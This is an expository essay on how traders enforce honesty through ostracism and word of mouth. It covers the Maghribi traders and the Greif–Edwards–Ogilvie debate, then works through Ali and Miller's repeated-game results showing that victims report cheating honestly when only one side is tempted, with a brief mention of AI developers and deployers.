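# Sharing reports of cheating when only one side is tempted to cheat: from repeated trade to AI developers and deployers

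## How traders punish cheating without a court

Private-order enforcement deters cheating without using the power of the state. Traders usually punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him. The victim takes his business elsewhere, and others who hear of the cheating may do the same. Historians have studied the practice among medieval merchants, and economists have modelled it with repeated games. Because it relies on news of cheating, it depends on whether the people who know of a cheat have reason to tell others about him honestly.

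A dispute from 1095 shows the problem such merchants faced. An agent who had received 70 dinars from a merchant reported losing all but 20. The merchant felt certain that the agent had cheated him but could not sue, because Jewish law gave him no claim against an agent merely for bringing back much less than he took out. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) describes the dispute and notes that a middle-class family spent two or three dinars a month. The missing 50 would therefore have supported a family for roughly a year and a half to two years.

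### The Maghribi traders

Merchants risked being cheated by agents because the alternative was to travel with every cargo. An agent in Palermo could sell goods for a merchant in Egypt, but the merchant could not see the price they fetched, the bribe paid at the port or the damage done at sea, so the agent could report a low price and keep the difference. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, nevertheless ran much of their eleventh-century Mediterranean trade through agents. Their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo) kept a storeroom, or *geniza*, for discarded writings that might contain the name of God.

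Avner Greif, an economic historian at Stanford, argued that the traders policed their agents themselves. Merchants hired mostly from their own group, and they would not hire an agent who had cheated any other member. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, put the argument into a game-theoretic model. In the model, a merchant who has lost nothing still turns away a capable agent who once cheated somebody else, because an agent with a bad name has little future business left to protect. He will cheat in situations where an agent with a good name would not, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest, so it is cheaper to hire someone else. This reasoning holds even if cheats are not dishonest by nature, as long as merchants expect one another to shun them.

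In one case from the letters, word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled another Maghribi's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily broke off their dealings with him. He complained in a letter that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. Greif (2012) reports in *The Maghribi traders* that the historian Jessica Goldberg found that Abūn cleared his name but still had little success keeping or extending his network.

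Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, economists at Cambridge, rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They pointed out that the Maghribis had Jewish courts and could also turn to Muslim judges, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Business friends who cooperated informally often had formal partnerships too. Edwards and Ogilvie concluded that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work. They later read Abūn's letter as evidence that his accusers had gone to a court of law. Greif answered that the original uses *majlis*, a hall where people gather, rather than the Hebrew term for a law court.

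Much of the rest of the quarrel is about how many court cases the sources show. Greif went through the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite and found at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents that reached a court. In a main collection of 745 documents, at most six are court papers that might reflect such a dispute, whereas about 15 per cent of the content of the merchants' letters is about how other traders behaved. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that papers from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in a synagogue's storeroom. Greif noted that the storeroom held plenty of Arabic papers. The counts cannot settle the matter anyway because, as Greif himself points out, few cases could mean either that a court deterred cheating or that nobody trusted it.

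The individual cases are better evidence. Yahūda ben Mūsā of Alexandria sued a partner only about ten years after their partnership began, when he heard that the man was in Fustat. Ya‘qūb ibn ‘Allān of Fustat appealed to the court several times against his Tunisian agent, to no effect, and then threatened to publicise the agent's conduct among Jewish communities "in east and west" unless the court acted. Meanwhile, people who owed the agent money withheld it. Ya‘qūb used the court and the threat to his agent's reputation together, and the threat seems to have had more force.

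The two sides have moved closer than their tone suggests. In the 2012 version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie still hold that the Maghribis enforced agency agreements through the legal system, but they grant that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement. Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, presents this as a retreat from their 2008 claim that the law was the main mechanism. He says that courts and reputation generally both matter. The two sides still disagree about how much each mattered. Greif has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether traders punished people who had not harmed them, since some such traders stopped dealing with Abūn because of what they had heard.

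### Why a lost future can outweigh a gain today

Economists describe a lasting business relationship as a repeated game, in which the parties face the same choice many times and each can base its next move on what happened before. In any one round, the agent is tempted to keep the money because he would do better that round, but the income he would lose in later rounds may deter him.

Later income counts for less than income today, and the discount rate measures how much less. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, 1.10 dinars next year are now worth one dinar, and 4 dinars every year for ever are worth 4/0.10, or 40 dinars. The chance that a connection will end even if nobody cheats, through bankruptcy or a shift in trade, works like a higher discount rate because it makes later rounds less likely to happen.

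Suppose now that an agent can pocket 50 dinars, as in the case of 1095, and (an invented figure) that honest service to each merchant earns him 4 dinars a year. Then

4/0.10 = 40 < 50 < 80 = 2 × 4/0.10.

Under bilateral enforcement, only the merchant whom a trader cheated stops doing business with him, while under multilateral enforcement, other merchants who hear of the cheating stop too. The threat of losing two merchants' business deters the trader from cheating, even though the threat of losing one merchant's business does not.

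The economists S. Nageeb Ali and David Miller find the same doubling in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (2016), which models partners who choose how much to stake on each other. Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random, each pair λ times a year on average, and r is the discount rate. At each meeting both partners choose an effort *a*, which lowers the payoff of the one who makes it by *a*² and raises the other's by *a* + *a*². If both work, each nets *a*. If Ann shirks while Bob works, she nets *a* + *a*², so her temptation is *a*². Her future with Bob is worth λ*a*/r. She works as long as *a*² is no greater than λ*a*/r, so the pair can sustain any effort up to λ/r. If shirking would lose her Carol as well as Bob, the limit rises to 2λ/r.

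That figure assumes that Carol always learns the truth before she next deals with Ann. An agent who could rob both merchants on the same day would gain 100 dinars and lose 80, so having a second merchant would not make him more honest. Wolitzky's survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022) gives the general result, which goes back to Bernheim and Whinston's 1990 work on firms that compete in many markets. If a trader's dealings are identical, take place at the same time, have payoffs that simply add up and are visible to all, the number of partners makes no difference, because the best way to cheat is to cheat everyone at once. Extra partners strengthen the deterrent to the extent that a trader must cheat them one at a time and the later ones hear about it before they deal with him.

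Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) had laboratory subjects play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. Subjects cheated significantly less when each round might, at random, be followed by another. Wolitzky describes evidence from outside the laboratory, a survey by Karlan and colleagues in two shantytowns of Lima. Their model treats friendships as collateral. A chain of acquaintances can vouch for a borrower, who loses those friendships if he defaults. The survey supported a fairly specific prediction of the model, that a chain's usefulness depends largely on its weakest link.

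### Shunning the cheat or punishing everyone

Greif's merchants punished cheating by ostracism, which targets one person. Under permanent ostracism, everyone who learns that a trader has cheated stops dealing with him for good but keeps dealing with the others. A group that practises forgiveness shuns him for a time and then readmits him. Either way, the others must know who he is and what he did.

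Contagion can deter cheating even in a market where traders meet at random and cannot recognise one another. A victim cannot name the trader who cheated him, but he can cheat everyone he meets from then on. Each of his victims does the same, and in time trust collapses across the whole market. A patient trader who foresees this will not cheat first, because he would lose his own future trade. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation in this way even when its members know only what has happened to them personally.

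The threat can fail because a victim may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the collapse. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by softening the punishment until a trader who has seen no cheating is exactly indifferent between cooperating and cheating. Cheating becomes more attractive as more traders cheat, so a trader who has seen some cheating will want to cheat too. Ellison also showed that the arrangement can withstand small amounts of random error. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) extended contagion to some games other than the prisoner's dilemma, including one between buyers and sellers, though the strategies become complicated.

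Contagion fails in a large market if even a small share of traders always cheat. Wolitzky reports that he and Takuo Sugaya proved that if each trader has a small, independent chance of being someone who always cheats, then in a large enough anonymous market the average trader does little better than if everyone cheated, however patient the traders are. One cheat more or less hardly changes what the others see, so a trader's own conduct has little effect on how the rest will treat him.

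Recognising one's partners does not solve this problem if any two traders meet only rarely. The larger the population, the more information it takes to monitor everyone, but a trader's own dealings supply only one observation per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that gossip can make cooperation possible again under fairly mild conditions, if partners tell each other their opinion of everybody else before they deal.

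### Where the news comes from

Most models of ostracism supply the information more simply, by giving each trader a label or record that a partner can read. An early version in Kandori's article shows that the community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a systematic rule revises it. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995), Takahashi (2010), Heller and Mohlin (2018) and Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) later studied what different kinds of record can support.

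A record that lists only a trader's own actions can give the same black mark to a trader who cheats an honest partner and to one who withholds cooperation from a known cheat. Let g be what a trader gains by cheating a cooperative partner, and ℓ what he loses by cooperating with a partner who cheats. The future value of a clean mark must be at least g, or he will cheat honest partners, and no more than ℓ, or he will cooperate with cheats to protect his record. When g is greater than ℓ, no value meets both conditions, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only strict equilibrium (one in which every trader would lose by departing from it) is universal cheating. A record that also shows what the partner did solves this problem if traders are patient enough. The option of walking away can also solve it, which is a point in favour of ostracism as a punishment. A trader who expects honest treatment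 has no wish to leave, so a refusal to deal never looks like an attempt to cheat.

Other work looks at particular institutions that kept traders informed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) gave this role to the private judges who applied the "law merchant", a body of commercial custom, at medieval trade fairs.

In the models with automatic records, a fixed rule records what happened whether or not anyone wants to report it. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, observe that Greif's model makes a similar assumption, since his merchants pass on news of a cheat mechanically. Real merchants did not always do so. Ricardo Court, a historian whom Greif cites, read thousands of letters from sixteenth-century Genoa and found none that gave the details of a deal to an outsider. Greif suggests that a victim who hopes to win compensation in court may keep quiet so that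 the cheat keeps his other clients and can pay. Among the Maghribis, a merchant had a reason to speak up, because he could use exposure to press an agent for compensation. A theory of ostracism therefore has to include the victim's own interest in reporting or staying silent.

Ali and Miller therefore ask whether anyone has reason to pass on news of cheating truthfully. They find that honest reporting is hard to sustain when each party to a deal gains in the short run by cheating the other, and easy when only one of them does.

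The question also applies to AI developers, the firms that train models and give others access to them, and to deployers, the firms and people who use those models, often to serve their own customers. Developers might warn one another about deployers or report on each other, and deployers might report on the vendors that sell them AI products.

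## When both sides are tempted, victims keep quiet

Ostracism doubled the effort that Ann, Bob and Carol could sustain, from λ/r to 2λ/r, but only because the benchmark model forced everyone to reveal everything. Even Ann had to tell Carol that she had cheated Bob. Ali and Miller then let all three choose what to reveal. Ann keeps quiet, and so does Bob, because he does better by hiding what Ann did and cheating Carol himself.

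### Bob's choice

At each meeting, the two partners speak in random order and then choose their efforts at the same time. Each sees everything that happens in his own partnerships but nothing that happens between the other two, not even whether they have met. He can show or withhold proof of any past dealing, but he cannot forge it. As before, effort *a* lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by *a*² and raises the partner's by *a* + *a*².

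Suppose each pair meets once a year on average (λ = 1) and the discount rate is 50 per cent a year (r = 0.5), which is high but keeps the numbers small. An income of 1 at every future meeting with one partner is then worth λ/r = 2. The bilateral limit on effort is therefore also 2, and the forced-honesty limit is 4.

Suppose next that Ann can hide her own guilt but Bob still tells the truth. If Ann cheats Bob and then meets Carol before Bob does, she can cheat Carol too. The chance that Carol has met neither of them by time *t* is e^(−2λt), so after discounting, this second opportunity is worth λ/(r + 2λ), or 0.4, as much as the first. Ann stays honest as long as

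(*a* + *a*²) × (1 + λ/(r + 2λ)) ≤ *a* + 2λ*a*/r.

The left side is what she expects to gain from cheating Bob and perhaps Carol, and the right side is what she gets from working today and with both of them in future. The highest effort that meets the condition is (r + 4λ)/(r + 3λ) times the bilateral level. Here that is an effort of about 2.57, at which both sides equal 12.86. Slow news removes about 70 per cent of the benefit of ostracism, even before we account for Bob's own motives.

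Suppose all three have been working at 2.57 when Ann cheats Bob. Bob next meets Carol, who speaks first and has nothing to report. If he tells her about Ann, the two shun Ann for good. Each then has only one partner to lose, so they can sustain an effort of just 2, and Bob gets 2 today and a future worth 4, or 6 in all. If he hides what happened, Carol works at 2.57 as usual, and Bob can shirk and collect 2.57 + 2.57², or about 9.18. Carol will never work with him again, but he still gets more than the 6 he would get by telling her.

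Bob would tell the truth only if *a* + *a*² were no more than 6, which means an effort of 2 or less. He and Carol could sustain that much effort without reports about Ann. Honest reporting is therefore possible under permanent ostracism "only if it is redundant", as Ali and Miller put it.

Bob keeps quiet about Ann because reporting her would reveal to Carol that he has less to lose than Carol thought, not because he fears Ann or objects to Carol punishing her. Cheating Carol would once have lost him Ann's cooperation too, but he has now lost that anyway. At an effort of 2.57, he gains 6.61 by cheating Carol, while his future with her is worth at most 5.14. Carol would lower her effort if she knew this.

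### From three people to any number

Ali and Miller's Theorem 1 extends the result to groups of any size. In every permanent ostracism equilibrium, nobody can expect to earn more than under bilateral enforcement. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies that nobody would want to depart from at any point in the game, including points reached only if someone misbehaves. The theorem also covers payoffs more general than *a* and *a*², as long as the temptation to shirk grows faster than the value of the deal.

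The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Bob and Carol would work at some level above the bilateral limit when neither has anything bad to report, and that everyone else in the group has cheated Bob since he last met Carol. Carol speaks first and doesn't know this. If Bob tells her, they must both shun all the others for good, so the most they can sustain together is the bilateral limit. At that limit, by definition, staying honest is worth exactly as much as cheating once. If Bob says nothing, he can cheat Carol at the higher level, which gains him more than telling her would. He therefore hides what he knows, which contradicts the assumption that innocent people tell one another the truth. The same argument applies to any level above the bilateral limit, however slightly, so the group cannot sustain one.

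With three people, the imagined history contains a single act of cheating. In a group of twenty, eighteen people must have cheated Bob since he last saw Carol. The theorem covers even this history because permanent ostracism, as Ali and Miller define it, requires innocent people to be honest and go on cooperating whatever has happened. One could reasonably object that no real group plans for so much cheating, and that if Ann alone had cheated Bob, he would still have eighteen other partners to lose. In their 2022 article, Ali and Miller grant that their requirement may take the principle to "a logical extreme", and that innocent traders might stop dealing with one another once several others had become outcasts. The theorem would not apply to a group with such a rule. The three-person example is therefore better evidence of a temptation that real victims might feel, while the theorem shows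 that a large group could not follow permanent ostracism exactly as defined.

Smaller changes to the model make little difference. If people can meet only at fixed intervals, ostracism can do somewhat better than bilateral enforcement. Ann and Bob could work harder whenever one of them proves that she worked honestly with Carol in the period just before, because she has had no time to cheat since. In their online appendix, Ali and Miller show that this advantage vanishes as the intervals shrink, because meetings in successive periods become rare. They also find that the limit on ostracism still holds when partners speak simultaneously, provided that innocent partners never work below the bilateral level and a victim does not assume, without good reason, that his partner already knows what happened to him.

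### Buyers and sellers

Ali and Miller (2022) study a market in which buyers and sellers meet in pairs at rate λ. The buyer pays a price p, and the seller delivers goods of quality q, which are worth q to the buyer and cost the seller c(q). Both act at the same time, so the buyer can withhold payment and the seller can deliver nothing. The ratio c(q)/q rises with q, so it is a convenient measure of the volume of trade.

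Under bilateral enforcement the buyer pays only if p is no greater than (λ/r)(q − p), the value of his future gains from this seller. The seller delivers only if c(q) is no greater than (λ/r)(p − c(q)). When both conditions hold with equality, the price is λ/(r + λ) of the buyer's value and the cost is λ/(r + λ) of the price, so the most that a pair can sustain is

c(q)/q = (λ/(r + λ))².

With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, this comes to 4/9. In an invented example, goods worth 9 to the buyer would sell for 6 and cost the seller 4. A buyer who refused to pay would save 6 but lose a surplus of 3 at every later meeting, which is also worth 6. A seller who delivered nothing would save 4 but lose a profit of 2 at every later meeting, which is also worth 4. The fraction is squared because the gains from trade must be large enough to deter both the buyer and the seller from cheating.

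Proposition 0 of the article states that permanent ostracism cannot raise this ceiling when both sides are tempted. The proof resembles the earlier one. Suppose a buyer knows that everyone except himself and one seller has cheated. If he tells this seller, they can sustain nothing better than the bilateral deal, which is worth 3 to him today and 6 in future. If his silence would lead to a larger deal, with goods worth 10 to him, he does better to keep quiet, take the goods and not pay. Buyers in this market also meet each other just to talk, as do sellers, but these conversations do not raise the ceiling.

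### Proof, records and tokens

Hard evidence does not help, because Bob can hide the cheating by saying nothing. Ali and Miller's example rules out forgery, and letting people make things up would only give them more ways to deceive. Evidence is useful when a victim accuses someone who denies it, but here the victim and the cheat both want to keep Carol from finding out.

Bob can keep quiet safely because Carol does not know that he and Ann have met. If everyone could see when others met, Carol could ask Bob to show her what happened. Anyone with an honest dealing to show would show it, so she could infer from a refusal that someone had cheated. Ali and Miller conclude that permanent ostracism works well if meeting times are public and people can prove what they did.

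They also discuss a less demanding arrangement, which a referee suggested. Before each deal, the partners sign and time-stamp a document saying that they intend to deal, and send it to a public repository. At that point neither has cheated the other, and once the document is public neither can deny that they met. But the arrangement fails if anyone can prove only when they met. Ann and Bob would then each testify that both had worked, and Carol could not show otherwise.

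Wolitzky (2015), in *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, finds another way to penalize silence. He describes three people in a line, in which the first deals with the second and the second with the third. The third would like to punish the second for cheating the first, but she can hear about it only from the second, who will not tell her. Wolitzky's solution gives tokens to the two people at the ends and none to the one in the middle. The middle person has to get tokens from his partners to convince others that he has behaved well. He can hold tokens back, but he cannot pass on tokens that he failed to earn.

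Wolitzky proves that with tokens and talk, people can always achieve whatever they could have achieved if everyone saw everything. The proof requires that tokens can be divided without limit and that everyone knows how many each person had at the start. Talk alone is enough only if no single person can cut another off from the news. Ann, Bob and Carol meet this condition, since each can hear from both of the others. Wolitzky's result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because his players deal with all their partners in every period, so nobody can hide that a deal took place, and because he allows any kind of punishment.

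### Announcements and rewards

Ann and Bob might instead announce to everyone what each of them did, both at the same moment, right after they deal. If Ann expects Bob to reveal that she shirked, she loses nothing by revealing it herself, and the same is true for Bob. Ali and Miller find that this can support as much effort as if everyone saw everything. But the solution is fragile because both would prefer that the evidence stayed hidden. If revealing it had even a slight downside, or if one of them had to announce first, both would keep quiet and try to cheat Carol later.

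Carol could also reward Bob for telling her. In the example, a payment of about 3.2 would cover the difference between 6 and 9.18. Carol could afford that, since her partnership with Bob is worth 6 to her even after they shun Ann. Ali and Miller agree that such payments could raise effort above the bilateral level. But they also find that if both partners face the same choices and normally behave alike, neither can earn more from the partnership than in the two-person arrangement that suits him best. This limit is looser than the one in Theorem 1, because the arrangement that suits Bob best may be lopsided in his favor. Rewards may therefore be a remedy where partners can pay each other, though Ali and Miller do not know whether forgiveness could do better in such cases.

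### Forgiveness

Bob is tempted to cheat Carol because he has lost Ann for good. If the group will eventually readmit Ann, cheating Carol could lose him the chance to work with Ann again, because the others may still be shunning him when she returns. Carol can therefore trust him at a higher level of effort, even after he reports Ann.

To turn this into an equilibrium, Ali and Miller give each person a public clock that rings at random, and the group forgives a cheat when his own clock rings. Theorem 2 states that if

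r < 2λ(n − 3),

where n is the number of people, some scheme of this kind pays everyone strictly more than permanent ostracism. The hardest case is the one in which only Bob and Carol are still innocent. Forgiveness then gives Bob n − 2 other partners to look forward to, but it also shortens his own punishment if he cheats and gives him more people to cheat later. The condition ensures that the first effect outweighs the other two when forgiveness is rare. It can never hold with three people. At λ = 1 and r = 0.5 it holds with four or more.

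Suppose there are four people and each clock rings once in twenty years on average. Bob and Carol are the only innocent ones left, and the effort is 2. By the formulas in the proof, Bob expects to earn about 6.24 from working and 6.15 from cheating, counting what he earns until his own clock next rings. Under permanent ostracism, both figures would be 6. This small margin lets the group raise its effort from 2 to only about 2.05. A group of twenty with the same clocks could raise it to about 3.4.

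The gains are modest compared with the forced-honesty levels, which are 6 for four people and 38 for twenty. Most of the gap in the larger group arises because news spreads slowly. In this scheme only a cheat's first victim warns others, so a cheat can exploit many people before they hear about him. Forgiveness also has to be very rare. For four people who meet once a year, Ali and Miller calculate that the best rate of forgiveness never rises much above 0.05 a year, whatever the discount rate, so a cheat would wait about twenty years to be forgiven.

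Ali and Miller show that their scheme would do no better than bilateral enforcement if one clock readmitted everybody at once. Bob would then return at the same time as Ann and would gain nothing by staying innocent until then. The scheme also needs hard evidence at one point, when a cheat proves to each later victim that someone else was the first. Otherwise he could invent an earlier victim, and the real first victim would not know to warn anyone.

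A group can also readmit a cheat after she makes amends. For three people, Ali and Miller construct a scheme in which Ann must work while her innocent partner shirks, and what she loses by doing so cancels out what she gains from readmission. Bob now has reason to report her, and the three can sustain an effort of 2.57. Ann's temptation alone would limit them to the same level, so Bob's temptation to hide the truth no longer lowers the effort they can sustain. The scheme is hard to extend to four or more people, because they may not all know who is guilty.

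Lippert and Spagnolo (2004), in *Networks of Relations*, found a similar link between unforgiving punishment and silence in a model of traders arranged in a ring. Each trader values future trade enough to deter him from cheating one neighbour but not the other. He is honest with both only because, if he cheated, he would eventually lose the relationship he values. If punishment lasts forever, a trader who has lost that relationship has no reason left to be honest with his other neighbour, so he cheats him too and does not pass on what happened. In a ring of six, the wave of cheating takes four periods to reach the first cheat from the other side, even if news could travel faster.

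In Lippert and Spagnolo's forgiving scheme, the victim reports the cheat, who then makes amends by cooperating for a set number of periods while his neighbours do not. Afterwards they all resume normal dealings. The victim now wants to preserve his other relationship, so he passes the news on. If news travels faster than one link per period, the ring can survive with less patient traders than before. The published version, Spagnolo and Lippert's *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, concludes that contagion is a worse punishment in this setting because it discourages people from passing on information, which delays punishment. This model is quite different from Ali and Miller's but leads to the same remedy, which is some reassurance that their result does not depend on the random meetings they assume.

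Permanent exclusion can also fail because Ann and Bob, who both lose by never working together again, may secretly agree to start afresh. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, deal with this through penance. At her next meeting, the cheat does her partner a favour and gets nothing in return, while the others carry on as normal. The partner gains from this punishment and doesn't want to call it off. With penance, the chance to renegotiate doesn't make the group worse off when everyone can see everything. When people see only their own dealings, Ali and colleagues find some loss under contagion, but it becomes a negligible share of the total as the group grows.

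Ali and Miller point out that studies of real communities by Elinor Ostrom, Robert Ellickson and Greif describe much forgiveness, whereas most theories of ostracism favour the harshest punishment. Their explanation fits those studies, but it is hard to tell from the studies how much of the forgiveness it explains. People also forgive because they may have punished someone by mistake, or because both sides want to do business again.

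### A limit on one kind of punishment

Theorem 1 and Proposition 0 limit what permanent ostracism can achieve, but they do not limit every way of sustaining cooperation. Contagion, for example, can also sustain an effort of 2.57 among Ann, Bob and Carol, although it makes innocent people suffer for what Ann did.

The results also hold the discount rate fixed. Bilateral effort is λ/r, so it grows without limit as people become more patient. At r = 0.05, any pair can sustain an effort of 20 without help from anyone else. Permanent ostracism still adds nothing to that, but the pair may not need more. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) examines what very patient players can achieve with more elaborate punishments. Players tell one another who cheated, punish that person and then collect a reward for having followed the plan. Unlike permanent ostracism, the reward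 gives people a reason to carry out their part.

Even impatient traders who are all tempted to cheat may be able to do better by treating the two sides of the market differently. Ali and Miller suggest disciplining one side through bilateral enforcement and the other through permanent ostracism. For example, if buyers paid each seller only to keep that seller's future business, a buyer who reported one seller would have as much reason as before to pay the others.

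## When one side is tempted, reports can be honest

Traders can also solve Bob's problem by changing the order of moves. If every buyer pays before the seller delivers, only sellers can gain by cheating, and a buyer can report being cheated without giving anyone a reason to trust him less. Ali and Miller show that voluntary reports can then support as much trade as if traders were forced to report honestly.

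### Paying first

The market in this model has B buyers and S sellers, at least two of each. Every buyer meets every seller at random moments, λ times a year on average, to talk and then trade. Buyers also meet other buyers, and sellers meet other sellers, just to talk. Only the two people at a meeting know that it took place. When they talk, each gives the other a list of traders who have cheated, and nothing stops them from adding an innocent name or leaving out a guilty one. Economists call this cheap talk because traders give up nothing to send a list, and the list isn't proof of who cheated.

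As before, goods of quality q are worth q to the buyer and cost the seller c(q). If buyer and seller act at the same time, each can cheat the other, and permanent ostracism supports no more trade than bilateral enforcement does. If the buyer pays before the seller delivers, or the seller delivers before the buyer pays, only the one who acts second can gain by cheating.

Suppose the goods are worth 16 to the buyer and the price is 14. If the buyer pays only 10, the seller keeps the goods and he loses the 10. If he pays nothing, he gains nothing, whereas paying the full price gains him 2. The seller's response is credible because keeping the goods saves her the cost of supplying them. Under the rules of the equilibrium, she would even count as a cheat if she delivered anything to a buyer who had underpaid. Nobody holds the underpayment against the buyer later, because he has already been punished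 by not getting the goods.

### How much a seller will deliver

A seller who has been paid p can keep the money and deliver nothing. She can then do the same to other buyers until they hear about her. Let v be the value today of her chance to cheat one particular other buyer before he hears, as a fraction of the price. If everyone had to tell the truth about everyone else, she would deliver as long as

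p + (B − 1)pv ≤ p − c(q) + (Bλ/r)(p − c(q)).

The left side is what she gets by cheating this buyer and then as many of the other B − 1 as she can. The right side is her profit today plus her future profit from all B buyers. She will bear the highest cost when buyers pay the full value of the goods, so that p = q. The most trade that forced honesty can sustain is then

c(q)/q = [Bλ − (B − 1)rv]/(r + Bλ).

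The speed of news affects this benchmark through v. If buyers never warned one another, v would be λ/(r + λ), and the benchmark would fall to the same value. A seller can sustain that much with each buyer separately, so ostracism without news adds nothing. If every buyer heard immediately, v would be zero and the benchmark would rise to Bλ/(r + Bλ).

A market with two buyers, Bob and Dan, and two sellers, Sara and Tess, shows how to find v. Suppose every pair meets once a year on average and the discount rate r is also 1, or 100 per cent a year. Sara has just cheated Bob, and three meetings could now change her prospects. She may meet Dan and cheat him, Bob may meet Dan and warn him, or Bob may meet Tess and tell her. The three are equally likely to come next, and each has a weight of 1/4 after discounting.

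If Sara meets Dan first, she collects one more payment. If Bob warns Dan first, she gets nothing. If Bob tells Tess first, Sara can still cheat Dan, but now either Bob or Tess may warn him before she does. By the same reasoning, that weaker chance is worth 1/4 of a payment. So

v = 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.3125,

and the benchmark is (2 − 0.3125)/3, or 0.5625.

We can check this with goods that are worth 16, sell for 16 and cost the seller 9. If Sara cheats, she keeps 16 today, and her chance of cheating Dan is worth another 16 × 0.3125 = 5, for a total of 21. If she delivers, she makes 7 today, and her future trade with each of the two buyers is worth another 7, which also totals 21. She is therefore indifferent between cheating and delivering, as she should be at the limit.

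Under bilateral enforcement with buyers paying first, the cost could be at most 8, a ratio of 0.5. At a cost of 8, Sara would choose between keeping 16 and earning 8 today plus 8 in future from the same buyer. If the two sides acted at the same time, the cost could be at most 4, a ratio of 0.25.

### Why nobody gains by lying

The benchmark assumes that traders are forced to be honest, but real traders choose what to say. Proposition 1 of the article states that when buyers pay first, there is a permanent ostracism equilibrium that still reaches the benchmark. In it, buyers pay the full price to sellers they believe innocent and nothing to those they believe guilty. Innocent sellers deliver if they receive the full price, while guilty sellers deliver nothing. Everyone tells the truth about other people, and sellers say nothing about themselves.

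The proof checks that each kind of trader is willing to follow this plan. Suppose Bob, whom Sara has cheated, meets Tess. Tess takes his 16 and delivers the goods whether or not he tells her about Sara. When both sides could cheat, telling Carol about Ann made Carol trust Bob less, because he had one fewer partner to lose. Tess doesn't need to trust Bob, since she has his money before she delivers. Nothing he says to Tess or Dan changes what he gets from any later deal, so he has no reason to lie.

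Bob makes no profit in this equilibrium because he pays exactly what the goods are worth. Ali and Miller note that the argument does not depend on this. It requires only that his payoff from each deal be the same whatever he reports. If the price were 14 for goods worth 16, Bob would gain 2 from every honest seller whether or not he had reported Sara. But the seller would have less to lose, so she would deliver only if the goods cost her no more than 0.5625 × 14, or about 7.9. Leaving buyers a share of the gains therefore reduces trade somewhat but does not make their reports less honest.

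An innocent seller such as Tess has to be willing to deliver after any history, including one in which every other seller has cheated. In the market where both sides could cheat, such histories caused the trouble, because a victim who had shunned everyone else had little left to lose. Here nobody shuns buyers, so while Tess remains innocent she always has all of them to lose, and her choice is still between 21 and 21. She can also tell the truth about Sara without affecting her own sales, because the model leaves out competition between sellers.

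The benchmark assumes that once Sara has cheated Bob, she cheats every other buyer who has not heard about it. She might instead deliver to Dan for a while to keep him from finding out. If that earned her more, the formula would understate the value of cheating, and sellers would no longer be honest at the benchmark.

In the example, delivering to Dan would cost Sara 9 and preserve a chance to cheat him later that is worth only 5, or 4 if Tess already knows, so delivering is not worthwhile. With more buyers, the proof needs another step. At the benchmark, an innocent seller is indifferent between bearing the cost of the goods and letting a first buyer learn that she cheats. Once some people know, one more buyer finding out harms her less, because he might soon have heard from someone else and some of the people he would have warned already know. So she gains at least as much by saving the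 cost of the goods as by keeping him from finding out.

Ali and Miller make this precise by adapting an argument from Ellison's work on contagion. They fix a timetable of all future meetings and count the buyers who would learn about the seller only because this one extra buyer knew. The more people who know at the start, the smaller that group is. This holds for every timetable, so it also holds on average.

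The proposition holds whether partners speak in turn or at the same time. It requires no proof of what happened, whereas even hard evidence did not help when both sides could cheat. Trade also continues if a few sellers always cheat, because buyers shun them and keep trading with the rest. In a 2020 draft, Ali and Miller add that ordinary contagion cannot raise the average level of trade above the level in this equilibrium, though a more complex scheme might.

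Bob is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because he gets the same amount whatever he says. The proposition shows that honest reporting is possible, but traders could also settle into ignoring one another's reports. As Ali and Miller acknowledge, even a small disadvantage to speaking, fear of retaliation, rivalry between sellers or a habit of switching between buying and selling could give Bob a reason not to report honestly. Still, paying first removes the motive for silence that he had in the two-sided market, so a modest reward for reporting might get him to speak.

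### What still limits trade

When only sellers can gain by cheating, the need for honest reporting places no extra limit on trade. Trade is still limited to the forced-honesty benchmark, which depends on how patient traders are, how many partners a cheat would lose and how fast the news reaches them. The table gives the highest sustainable ratio of cost to value in a few invented markets. Each pair of traders meets once a year unless the table gives another rate, and buyers pay first in the last three columns.

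| Market | Both sides can cheat | Only sellers can cheat, no reports | Only sellers can cheat, honest reports | Only sellers can cheat, instant news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 buyers, 2 sellers, r = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| The same, but r = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The same, but r = 5 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| r = 1, buyers talk 10 times a year | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
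| 10 buyers, 2 sellers, r = 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

With two buyers, most of the improvement comes from changing the order of moves so that buyers pay first. This removes one of the two temptations that the gains from trade had to outweigh, and it raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.50 even if nobody reports anything. Reports add only another 0.06, because a seller who cheats one of two customers has just one other to lose.

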